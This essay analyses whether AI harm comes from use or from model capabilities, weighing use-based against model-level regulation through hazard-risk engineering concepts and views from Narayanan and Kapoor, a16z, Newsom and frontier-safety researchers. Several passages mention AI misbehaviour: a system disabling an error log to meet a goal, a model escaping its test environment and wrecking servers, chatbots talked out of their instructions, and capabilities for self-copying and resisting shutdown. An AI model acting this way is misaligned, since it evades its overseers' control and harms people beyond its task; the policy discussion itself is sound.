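# Does AI harm come from how a system is used or from what it can do?

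## What it means to say that harm comes from use

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must first decide what their rules apply to. Use-based regulation imposes duties on particular applications, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. Model-level regulation applies to the trained network behind those applications, and binds the company that makes it however customers use it. The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which apply the same skills to many tasks, including some their developers never planned for.

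Much of the case for use-based regulation rests on the premise that harm comes from applying a capability in a particular context. The essay *How should AI be regulated?* quotes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with a stake in several AI start-ups, as saying that "safety is a property of the application", not of the technology or model. He compared AI to the electric motor, which goes into blenders, electric vehicles, dialysis machines and guided bombs. Ng was arguing against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

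If harm comes from use, laws should regulate uses rather than models. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues for this and cites as precedent past laws that governed browsers and websites but not the protocols beneath them. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Lawmakers have partly taken the opposite approach. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act all use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a proxy for risk.

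### One model, two jobs

Suppose a reader pastes a novel into a chat window and asks for a two-page summary. A company connects the same model to its computer network, gives it an administrator's password and tools for changing settings, and tells it to keep everything running. The model in both cases is the same file of numbers, produced by training, and it does nothing until somebody runs it. The systems differ, because a system is the model together with the tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards it runs with. The context of use also differs, meaning who runs the system, for what purpose, with what access, and with what defences around it. The company's password is part of the system, while the servers it gives access to are part of the context. Because of these differences, a mistake in the summary does little harm, while a mistaken command on the network can stop the company's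 payroll.

Risk assessors mostly take the system as their unit of analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) does so explicitly, and includes the tools, the interfaces and the scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a job in many steps). How much to count as context is less settled. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) keeps to practical questions about who interacts with the model, who will use the output and what the output goes into. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) includes much more, even a hospital that relies too heavily on software because it is short of staff.

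Habli also defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm "caused by the use of AI". This makes the definition assume that harm comes from use. If a model did damage while nobody was using it, the damage would fall outside AI safety, which is odd and may not be what Habli intends.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety engineers have long used the terms hazard, exposure and risk to distinguish what could hurt people from what does. A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it does. Exposure is contact between a hazard and the people or things it could harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In *Hazard vs. Risk*, the European Food Safety Authority explains that a shark in the sea is a hazard and that swimming with it is a risk.

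Makers of medical devices work with a finer version, which van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, sets out. They can split the probability of harm in two: the probability that someone ends up in a hazardous situation, and the probability that the situation then leads to harm. In its guidance on the same standard, ISO (2020), the international standards body, gives the example of an insulated wire inside a device. The insulation cracks and leaves the wire bare. The user plugs the device in and switches it on, and the wire now carries 220 volts. Then the user opens the protective cover. Only at that last step does a hazardous situation exist, and even then the user may escape a shock. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps, if they are independent, gives the chance of exposure. The whole calculation, in its simplest form, is:

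risk = chance of exposure × chance of harm given exposure × severity

Suppose a company lets a model run its network. The hazard is the model's ability to wipe servers. Using invented numbers, say there is a 2% chance in any year that a mistaken wipe command reaches live machines, a 10% chance that the backups then fail, and a loss of $5 million if they do. The risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × $5,000,000, or $10,000 a year. If a human administrator would have made the same mistake in 1.5% of years, the company would have faced $7,500 of that risk without the model, and the marginal risk (what the model adds) is $2,500 a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes this kind of subtraction for cyberattacks and biological weapons, with an estimate of expected harm that depends on both the model's capability and the conditions of its deployment.

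The calculation shows why the premise appeals to people. Taking away the administrator's password reduces the chance of exposure to almost nothing, and testing the backups every week might reduce the 10% to 1%. Neither step changes what the model can do. But if the model is good enough at breaking into machines to get the password back without help, the chance of exposure depends partly on the model's capabilities and not only on the company's choices. The formula treats hazard and exposure as separate, but a sufficiently general capability can affect both.

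Multiplying probability by severity also has limits. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths the same value as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, though many people would not treat them alike. The standard for medical devices refers only to a "combination" of probability and severity. The probabilities may also be impossible to estimate. ISO distinguishes random faults, such as corrosion, from systematic faults, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. Many software errors are systematic, and the errors of AI models look much like them. For such faults, ISO advises manufacturers to focus on prevention rather than on estimating probabilities. Where nobody can estimate a probability, it allows manufacturers to judge whether a risk is acceptable by severity alone.

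It is also hard to decide what the hazard is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the example of a language model that produces biased text, where the hazard is a kind of output. Frontier AI developers, who make the most capable general-purpose models, watch for abilities, such as skill at designing weapons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself or only in a system that is also superintelligent and scheming. "Potential source of harm" is loose enough to cover an output, an ability or a goal, so we can't tell which of them is the hazard from engineers' vocabulary alone.

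### Ability, inclination and intent

The premise is about capability, which is what a system is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. The model with the administrator's password is capable of reading every employee's mail, but whether it does so unasked depends on its propensity. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers test for both, because a person can misuse a dangerous capability, or the system can use it harmfully when no one is misusing the system.

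Harm can come from a person through misuse, as when a fraudster has the model write letters in a bank's name. It can also come from the system through misalignment, which is the pursuit of ends or means that developers and users did not want. If a company asks for fewer error reports and the system switches off the error log, that is misalignment on a small scale. An accident, in the narrow sense, requires neither malice nor an unwanted goal. For example, while trying to do what the company asked, the system might confuse two servers with similar names and delete the wrong one.

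These terms vary between fields. In medical devices, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers a nurse's slip of the hand as well as deliberate abuse. Habli sorts harm by human intent, with unintended harm classed as an accident and malicious harm as a security event, which would make the disabled error log an accident. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separate "malicious use" from "malfunctions" and count both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. The difference matters for the premise because "a capability that someone applies" describes the fraudster well but fits the error log poorly, since the company applied the system but not to disable the log.

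### Where use begins

If harm comes from use, it should be possible to say when use starts. A model can go through up to six stages, and their order can vary.

| Stage | Who runs the model | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's own software, on practice tasks | Normally a closed environment |
| Testing | The developer's staff and outside evaluators | A test environment, sometimes with working tools |
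| Internal deployment | The developer's employees, for real work | The company's own code, data and machines |
| Limited access | Selected customers or researchers | Whatever those customers connect |
| General release | Anyone who signs up, through the developer's service | Whatever users connect, while the developer can still restrict or withdraw it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the network | Anything, and the developer cannot call it back |

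Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use, for instance in a product, and describe it as a "large increase in the model's exposure to the external world". Exposure can begin before deployment, since a model in testing already has some if its test environment is connected to the outside world or has a flaw that amounts to a connection.

On a narrow reading, use begins when a customer applies the model, whether during limited access or later. This reading suits use-based regulation, whose rules on hiring or medical diagnosis bind the people who hire and diagnose. On a broad reading, any run of the model is use, including training and testing. The broad reading makes the premise that harm comes from use nearly true by definition, since a model that nobody runs does nothing. But it also makes the premise useless for the argument about regulation, because if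 a developer's own test counts as use, then a rule on testing counts as a rule on use, and most of the objection to model-level rules disappears.

The ordinary meaning of "use" falls between these two readings. People use a thing when they run it to get a job done. Internal deployment is therefore use, but testing is not, because testers run the model to learn about it. On this reading, a model that escaped its test environment and damaged a stranger's server, as happened in 2026, would have done harm before anyone used it. Someone who argues that harm comes from use can avoid this result by switching to the broad reading, but should then keep to that reading when discussing what the law should cover.

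### Three claims in one sentence

"Harm is a capability applied in a context" can mean any of three things, and people who say it often switch between them.

- The causal claim: no harm happens until somebody uses the model.
- The epistemic claim: nobody can judge how dangerous a model is without naming a context.
- The practical claim: the point of use is the best place to intervene.

The causal claim is about events, and a single clear case of harm without use would refute it.

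The best evidence for the epistemic claim comes from engineers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineer limits the force of its grip. In the factory the people in danger are the maintenance crew, who need above all to be able to switch off its autonomy before they go near it. From the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, they write, benefit or risk "cannot be assessed except in the application context". One car-industry standard does allow engineers to analyse a component without knowing its final use, and one of the three advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor. The motor might drive each wheel separately, the rear axle alone, or some mixture, and covering every arrangement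 proved more complex than analysing one actual car, though not impossible. To get around this problem for AI, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment, whatever the setting.

In practice, the claim that harm comes from use is about which interventions work and what burdens they impose. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises an American bill that would punish people who make and spread intimate images without consent, whether they used an image generator or Microsoft Paint. Such a law does not have to keep up with the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the wider dispute. Supporters of model-centred rules hold that action at training and release can prevent later misuse, while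 critics reply that it prevents little harm and burdens science and competition. The essay leans towards the critics but also supports action beyond the point of use, on data sets, organisational procedures and professional training. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) likewise treats model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users as separate stages for policy, so a choice between regulating the model and regulating its use leaves out many of the options.

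Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. A nerve-gas shell that never leaks harms nobody until somebody fires it, so the causal claim holds. But a chemist can call the shell deadly without knowing where it will be used, and a government that acts only after it is fired is too late to prevent the harm. Jackson and colleagues point to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than trying to manage them. A shell has one purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands, most of them harmless. That may be an excellent reason to regulate models differently from shells, but it does not follow from the causal claim.

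In safety engineering, too, the last step leading to a harm is often a poor place to prevent it. A bare wire inside a device shocks nobody until a user opens the cover, but van Vroonhoven ranks remedies that depend on the user last. The manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protections such as covers and alarms, and rely on warnings and training for users only when those fall short.

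Now suppose only the epistemic claim is true. A developer tests a model that is skilled at breaking into networks, and the model escapes the test network and wrecks a hospital's records. Nobody was using the model, so the causal claim fails. Nobody could have judged how dangerous the test was from the model's skills alone, because the danger also depended on how well the developer had sealed the test network and what lay beyond it. Rules for customers would not have prevented the harm, since there were no customers.

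The practical claim can be true even when the causal and epistemic claims are both false. Suppose the developer of that same model later publishes its weights, and a million people download them. Suppose everyone now knows that the model can do harm before anyone uses it, and further tests have shown that it is dangerous in any setting where people could plausibly run it, so nobody needs to specify a setting to call it dangerous. No one can take the model back, so the remaining options are to strengthen the networks it might attack and to prosecute the people who attack them with it. The point of use is now the best place to intervene because publishing the weights ruled out the alternatives.

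## The view that harm comes from the context of use

People who hold that harm comes from use rely on different claims. Some need only the practical claim that the point of use is the best place to intervene, so a model that did damage before anyone used it would do little to weaken their argument. Others base their conclusions about regulation on the causal or the epistemic claim, and those conclusions are only as strong as the claim behind them.

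### One rule for very different jobs

The view became national policy in Britain. The UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) proposed regulating AI according to how people use it and how it affects them. The government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out a framework under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology" and declined to assign a risk level to any whole technology or sector. It argued that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. It also argued that even in critical infrastructure, software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger.

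This view holds that rules should be proportionate to the risk of each use. A single set of rules for every use of a model would either make a clothes shop pay for safeguards it doesn't need or do too little to protect hospital patients. Regulators who already know medicine or energy can judge each use separately. The government also wanted them to consider the harm of not using AI, which can be serious in health care and heavy industry. It warned that putting too much responsibility on the makers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), merely because third parties might use those models in many ways, would hamper innovation.

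In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why general-purpose models make the problem worse. Programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants all help someone make a decision about a person, so a lawmaker can write one set of duties on discrimination and transparency and expect it to fit them all. A general-purpose model can do any of these jobs, but it can also write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable material, draft legal documents, which may include invented facts or leak a client's secrets, and write software, which may have security holes. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, which are poor predictors of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules on the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

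Governor Newsom (2024) used a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm. Newsom objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

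Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out equally or more dangerous. This objection points the other way, because it concerns which models are dangerous and, if true, is a reason to regulate more of them. He also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Newsom's position therefore depends only on a weak form of the practical claim, that this bill put its duties in the wrong place. That claim is open to doubt, because by his own description the duties fell on the developers of large models and the companies that supply their computing power, not on the shop that uses such a model to answer its customers.

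Some people doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe that the governor thought the bill was not comprehensive enough, and pointed to heavy lobbying. AI companies were divided over the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Newsom's point about basic functions deserves an answer whatever his motives were.

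Large language models posed a difficulty for the UK government's approach. The government admitted that they were unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit, and that a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect every product built on it. If a thousand companies build on the same flawed model, a rule at the point of use requires each of them to find the flaw, though most know far less about the model than its maker does. In 2023 the government thought it premature to regulate such models, though it floated the idea of making developers report models above a certain size. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, published in February 2024, it kept its "context-based approach" but also asked what further responsibilities highly capable systems might call for, and made a case for future "targeted, binding requirements" on their developers. These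 positions were consistent because the government had claimed that risks differ greatly from one use to another and that regulators who know the use should mostly deal with them, not that a model is harmless until somebody uses it.

### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a bolder claim in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful question about AI safety without first specifying a context. This is a nearly unqualified version of the epistemic claim. They derive the practical claim from it and conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model.

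Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. Suppose he asks a language model for an email that tells a named employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to click on a link. In their own small tests, they found that models can write persuasive emails of this kind, tailored to one person from public information. But they write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the fraudster never shows to the model, and a manager with a real deadline might ask for exactly the same words. The model could refuse the fraudster only by refusing such emails to everybody. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work better because they check the link itself, and they work just as well on phishing emails that people write.

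This problem differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's rules with a deceptive prompt. Developers may some day fix jailbreaks, but the fraudster has not broken any of the model's rules, so there is no such flaw to fix.

The AI Snake Oil essay applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor write that information on how to create pathogens is easy to find online, and that the hard parts come later: obtaining raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. AI might help with those steps, but most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could be sure of not helping him only if it refused to help with any bioengineering. Propagandists, similarly, can mislead people without lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true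 but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could accurately summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who could then add the misleading context himself.

Proponents of this view compare an AI model to a general-purpose computer. A computer adds up a fraudster's accounts the same way it adds up a charity's, because its input includes the numbers but not what they are for. Nobody expects manufacturers to build a computer that can't be misused.

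Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards, so a model should refuse to make them. It can identify such requests from their content alone. Another is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. It can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still call that blanket refusal "a worthwhile tradeoff", one that many developers make, because it inconveniences users far less than a refusal to write emails would.

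That footnote weakens the main argument more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If a model can sensibly refuse a whole category of requests when refusal causes little inconvenience and the harm is serious, then safeguards in the model can work even when it doesn't know the user's purpose. How much they inconvenience legitimate users depends on the subject. Refusing every request to write an email would be absurd. Refusing a narrow set of questions about making viruses spread more easily would inconvenience some specialists, who could get access by proving who they are, and it might save a great many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a different answer on biology partly because they ask what it would take to be *sure* that a model could not help a terrorist. They rightly recommend email scanners, which don't meet that standard either.

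The phishing example also works only if the model does a small part of the job. A system that picks the victim from social media, writes the email, sets up the web page and collects the passwords has information about most of the fraud. The attacker can still hide his purpose by splitting the work between accounts, or by claiming that the victim's employer hired him to test its security. But a whole attack is harder to hide than a single email, and a developer can reasonably expect a system to detect more when it does more of the work.

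The AI Snake Oil essay notes that companies that run a model as a service can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, compare them with an attack that has since come to light, and suspend the account. The essay treats this as far easier than building safety into the model, and suggests requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Such monitoring is part of the system, and the company that runs the system is often the developer. Developers can therefore still have many duties even if, as the essay argues, safety is not a model property. The essay also limits that claim mainly to misuse and says it applies less strongly to accidents.

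### Tests without a task

If nobody can judge a model's danger without a context, people should learn little from testing the model on its own. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Developers of a program that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan can hold back some past loans from training, have the program predict how they turned out, and count its mistakes. They can also check whether it makes more mistakes for one group of borrowers than another. This test has an obvious target and covers the kind of case the program will meet in practice, and another team can repeat it.

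A general-purpose language model is first trained to predict missing words, which is not in itself a task people need done. Testers therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that bear little resemblance to what people do with the model. Wang and colleagues describe the link between these abilities and performance on specific real-world tasks as often "quite tenuous". For example, a bank would learn almost nothing from a model's reasoning score about whether the model would treat borrowers fairly.

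That supports a modest version of the epistemic claim. It is evidence against substituting general tests for tests of a particular use, but it doesn't show that tests of a model can never reveal a danger. For example, a test with a clear target is to have a model try to break into a copy of a company's network and record how far it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor want more tests of roughly this kind. They want red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to build strong attack tools from the newest models and warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. In the AI Snake Oil essay they add that outsiders should lead this work. A developer has a reason not to check whether its model is good for hacking. If it discovers that the model is, and it has no way to prevent that use, it must either hold the model back or admit to releasing it knowingly.

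A hacking test specifies an attack, which supporters of use-based regulation could call a context, but it leaves out the customer, the product and the industry. Use-based regulation needs those details to decide who has which duties to whom, whereas a government could act on the test result before any of them existed. The epistemic claim would still be true in the sense that somebody had to imagine an attack, but it would no longer be a reason to wait until there is a use to regulate.

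Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate uses and their effects, rely sparingly on technical measures such as compute, and consider the whole chain of events leading to a harm instead of the AI system alone. What they say about tests depends on the epistemic claim, and the rest depends on the practical claim. Their case also depends on regulators having no single aim across all of a model's uses. That holds for stories, contracts and software, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such aim, protecting the public from a few severe dangers that a highly capable model could pose in many settings.

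### Punishing the user

The venture capital firm a16z holds a simpler version of the view. It argues that a murderer is guilty whatever weapon he used, and that when someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict the making of hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are likewise illegal with or without AI. The firm therefore thinks governments mostly need to enforce existing laws, perhaps by giving prosecutors technical training and helping agencies share information. It argues that rules on development would not change whether a criminal is liable, but would heavily burden start-ups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as a large company can. If start-ups drop out, it says, consumers will have fewer products to choose from.

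The worry about start-ups is fair, but how serious it is depends on which companies a rule covers. A rule limited to the most expensive models spares most small companies, though not those trying to train such models themselves. Newsom criticised SB 1047 for this limit because it missed smaller models. The two objections to the bill therefore conflict, since covering smaller models to meet Newsom's would impose more of the costs that a16z fears.

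The hammer is also a convenient example, as a reader who teaches law pointed out in a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay. People have used planes for terrorism, and medicines fed the opioid crisis, but governments do more than punish the culprits. They also have elaborate rules to make sure that planes and drugs are safe in ordinary use, and even in slightly careless use. Hammers aren't regulated this way because they behave predictably and one person can do only so much damage with a hammer. Deciding whether an AI model is more like a hammer or more like a drug requires looking at what the model can do, which the comparison with hammers was supposed to make unnecessary.

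Of the versions of this view, a16z's relies most on the causal claim that harm comes from use. A law against harmful conduct works by holding the person who did the harm responsible, so it needs such a person. If a model damages a stranger's server during its developer's own test, there is no fraudster or careless customer to prosecute, and only the people who built and ran the model can be held responsible. a16z could answer that the developer was the user in that case, but if "use" includes testing, a16z would have no objection in principle to rules on testing.

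Punishment is also limited as a form of prevention because it comes after the harm. The prospect of prison deters some fraudsters, but it does much less to deter attackers whom prosecutors cannot reach. Courts can order convicted fraudsters to repay their victims, but they cannot reverse an epidemic.

### Restriction or resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI systems develop dangerous abilities which surprise even their makers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan regard a measure as more extraordinary the more it does any of three things:

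- It acts on anticipated harm rather than demonstrated harm, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these a measure does, the stronger the justification it needs. SB 1047 would have counted as extraordinary in the first two respects but not the third, since a legislature debated and passed it. The second also assumes that somebody other than the developer causes the harm. That is true when a criminal misuses a model, but if the system does something nobody asked for, the developer may be as directly responsible as anyone.

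Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to restricting AI capabilities is that the restrictions won't last. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked up to a point, with enormous effort, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The core techniques are well known, rivals can match the best models within months, and anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict those downloads, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries.

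Supporters of this view find precedents in the history of computing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an American senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. American officials also tried to restrict encryption software, which they feared would shield criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch later rolled back those limits, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

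The Knight Institute essay recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restriction. When internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, made better browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster. Governments did not ration computers, and they did not restrict fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human can match. They were free to everyone, and defenders gained because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider could. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking dangerous substances, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that others can close the gaps they find.

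This is the most robust version of the view because it depends only on the practical claim. A hospital that has repaired its servers is safer against both a criminal with an AI tool and a model that has escaped from a test. The case for resilience doesn't depend on who or what causes the harm, or on whether anyone can measure a model's danger in advance.

This view depends on timing and money. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. So they differ from moderate supporters of model-level rules mainly over how much time a restriction gains and what it costs. The comparison with fuzzers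 may also overstate the defenders' advantage. A fuzzer reports a crash, but a skilled person must still turn that crash into a break-in. An AI system that can do both removes much of the labour that used to slow attackers down.

They also acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience, which would require Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. The president alone can impose a restriction. A fair comparison has to consider the resilience that government is likely to deliver, and a government that is bad at funding hospital security may have to settle for slowing the threat down. Resilience also has costs. The 2026 essay counts the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but in 2024 the same two authors wrote that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that developers morally ought to bear some of it.

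### Whether tools are neutral

The comparisons with hammers and computers draw on an older idea in the philosophy of technology, that only the use of a tool, and not the tool itself, can be good or bad. Joseph Pitt defends this idea in *Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). He argues that values belong to people, who reveal them through their choices. Someone who inspects a road will find stone and pavement but no values. He also argues that so many people with different aims contribute to a large project that it is hard to say whose values the result would contain.

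Langdon Winner had argued the contrary in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people, who travelled by bus, away from his parks and beaches. Historians have since questioned whether Moses intended this. But Winner's point doesn't depend on the intention, because a bridge too low for buses keeps bus passengers out whatever its designer intended, and continues to do so after his death. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller also emphasises durability, arguing that values can be part of an artefact through its material properties and that, because artefacts last, those values have effects well beyond the people who designed and built them.

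Pitt can accept that the bridge stops the bus and still deny that it contains a value. For the regulation of AI, however, what matters is how design affects what people do. Design makes some uses easier than others, and when something becomes easier, more people do it. Twenty years ago, anyone with patience and photo-editing software could fake an intimate picture. An image generator lets people do it in seconds without any skill, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge that open models add substantially to this harm. Developers also shape a model more than a manufacturer shapes a general-purpose computer, since they choose what it learns from and train it to refuse some requests. A model is therefore less neutral than the comparison with a computer suggests, even if no one could find a value in its weights.

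None of the three claims about harm follows from Pitt's thesis. A smallpox sample has no values, yet it can infect a laboratory worker whom nobody meant to hurt, so a thing can be neutral in Pitt's sense and still do harm before anyone uses it. Proving Winner and Miller right would not settle where governments should intervene either. Even if Moses did build prejudice into his bridges, buying smaller buses might have been the cheapest way to get people to the beach.

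## The view that a dangerous capability is a hazard before anyone uses it

Some AI researchers think an ability to design weapons or break into a power company's network is a hazard as soon as a model has it. They think developers of the most capable models should take precautions before any customer uses them, much as laboratories guard smallpox even when nobody plans to use it.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in domains that look low-risk. They were responding to the many proposals, including the draft of the EU's AI Act, that focused on where people would deploy AI and listed high-risk applications. Any regulator would put a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop near the bottom of a list of dangerous uses. But if the model behind it is also very good at finding security flaws,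 a visitor who talks the chatbot out of its instructions gets expert help with hacking at the shop's expense.

The shop could add a filter that blocks everything except questions about clothes and orders. People who think harm comes from how a system is used would recommend this kind of fix, and it would probably work for this shop. But the shop would have to know that its chatbot has a skill the shop never asked for, and every other business that rents the same model would have to do the same.

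Shevlane and colleagues limit the argument to "extreme" risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society. They leave out models that do an important job badly, and harm that depends mainly on wider social and economic forces. The argument therefore doesn't cover a program that misreads medical scans, and rules on medical uses may work well for it. Shevlane and colleagues also want regulators to assess both the riskiness of the domain and the dangerous properties of the model, so their proposal adds to use-based regulation rather than replacing it.

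### Why precautions might have to come first

Anderljung and colleagues, writing in the same year, named three features of frontier AI that make it hard to regulate by use. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent the misuse of a model they have deployed, and capabilities spread quickly. Combined with what Shevlane and colleagues wrote, this gives an argument in four steps:

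1. General skill widens the range of settings in which a model could do serious harm.
2. Nobody can list those settings in advance.
3. Nobody can undo the theft or open release of a model.
4. So some precautions must come before use.

The claim about general skill is based on how hard it is to do great harm. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-funded terrorist groups, determined to kill many people, often fail. If they lack competence, a model that is competent at more tasks can help with more of their plans. It can also help the people trying to stop them. Anderljung and colleagues accept that automatic searches for software flaws could end up helping defenders more than attackers if defenders find and repair the flaws faster. Wider skill therefore makes more kinds of harm possible, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of harm.

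Nobody can list the dangerous settings, partly because of how developers make these models. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because people also discover skills in models already in use. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to new tools. Rules for a few safety-critical industries would not cover many of the people who end up with the new skill, and Anderljung and colleagues note that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate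 than power companies.

This step also weakens the case for testing models in advance. If nobody can foresee all the ways a model could do harm, testers can't either, and a clean result may only mean that they tested for the wrong things. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against trusting such tests too far. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. But OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if someone can measure it and describe a plausible path from it to severe harm. That is a sensible way to decide what to test, and a separate list covers less understood abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Even so, neither list can include a danger that nobody has thought of, and such dangers are a large part of the reason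 for acting early.

Anderljung and colleagues also concede that, when it comes to misuse, the harmfulness of a model's action "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point a year later, using phishing emails as an example, and concluded that most defences belong outside the model. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover development and release as well as what happens afterwards. These conclusions are compatible. If a model can't distinguish a fraudster from a manager with a real deadline, or a terrorist from a virologist, there is reason both to scan emails for malicious links and to decide beforehand who gets to ask the model about viruses.

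In 2023, developers spent tens of millions of dollars to create the most advanced models, but running a finished model cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February of that year, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Someone could also steal a model's weights before any release, since they exist as soon as the model is trained.

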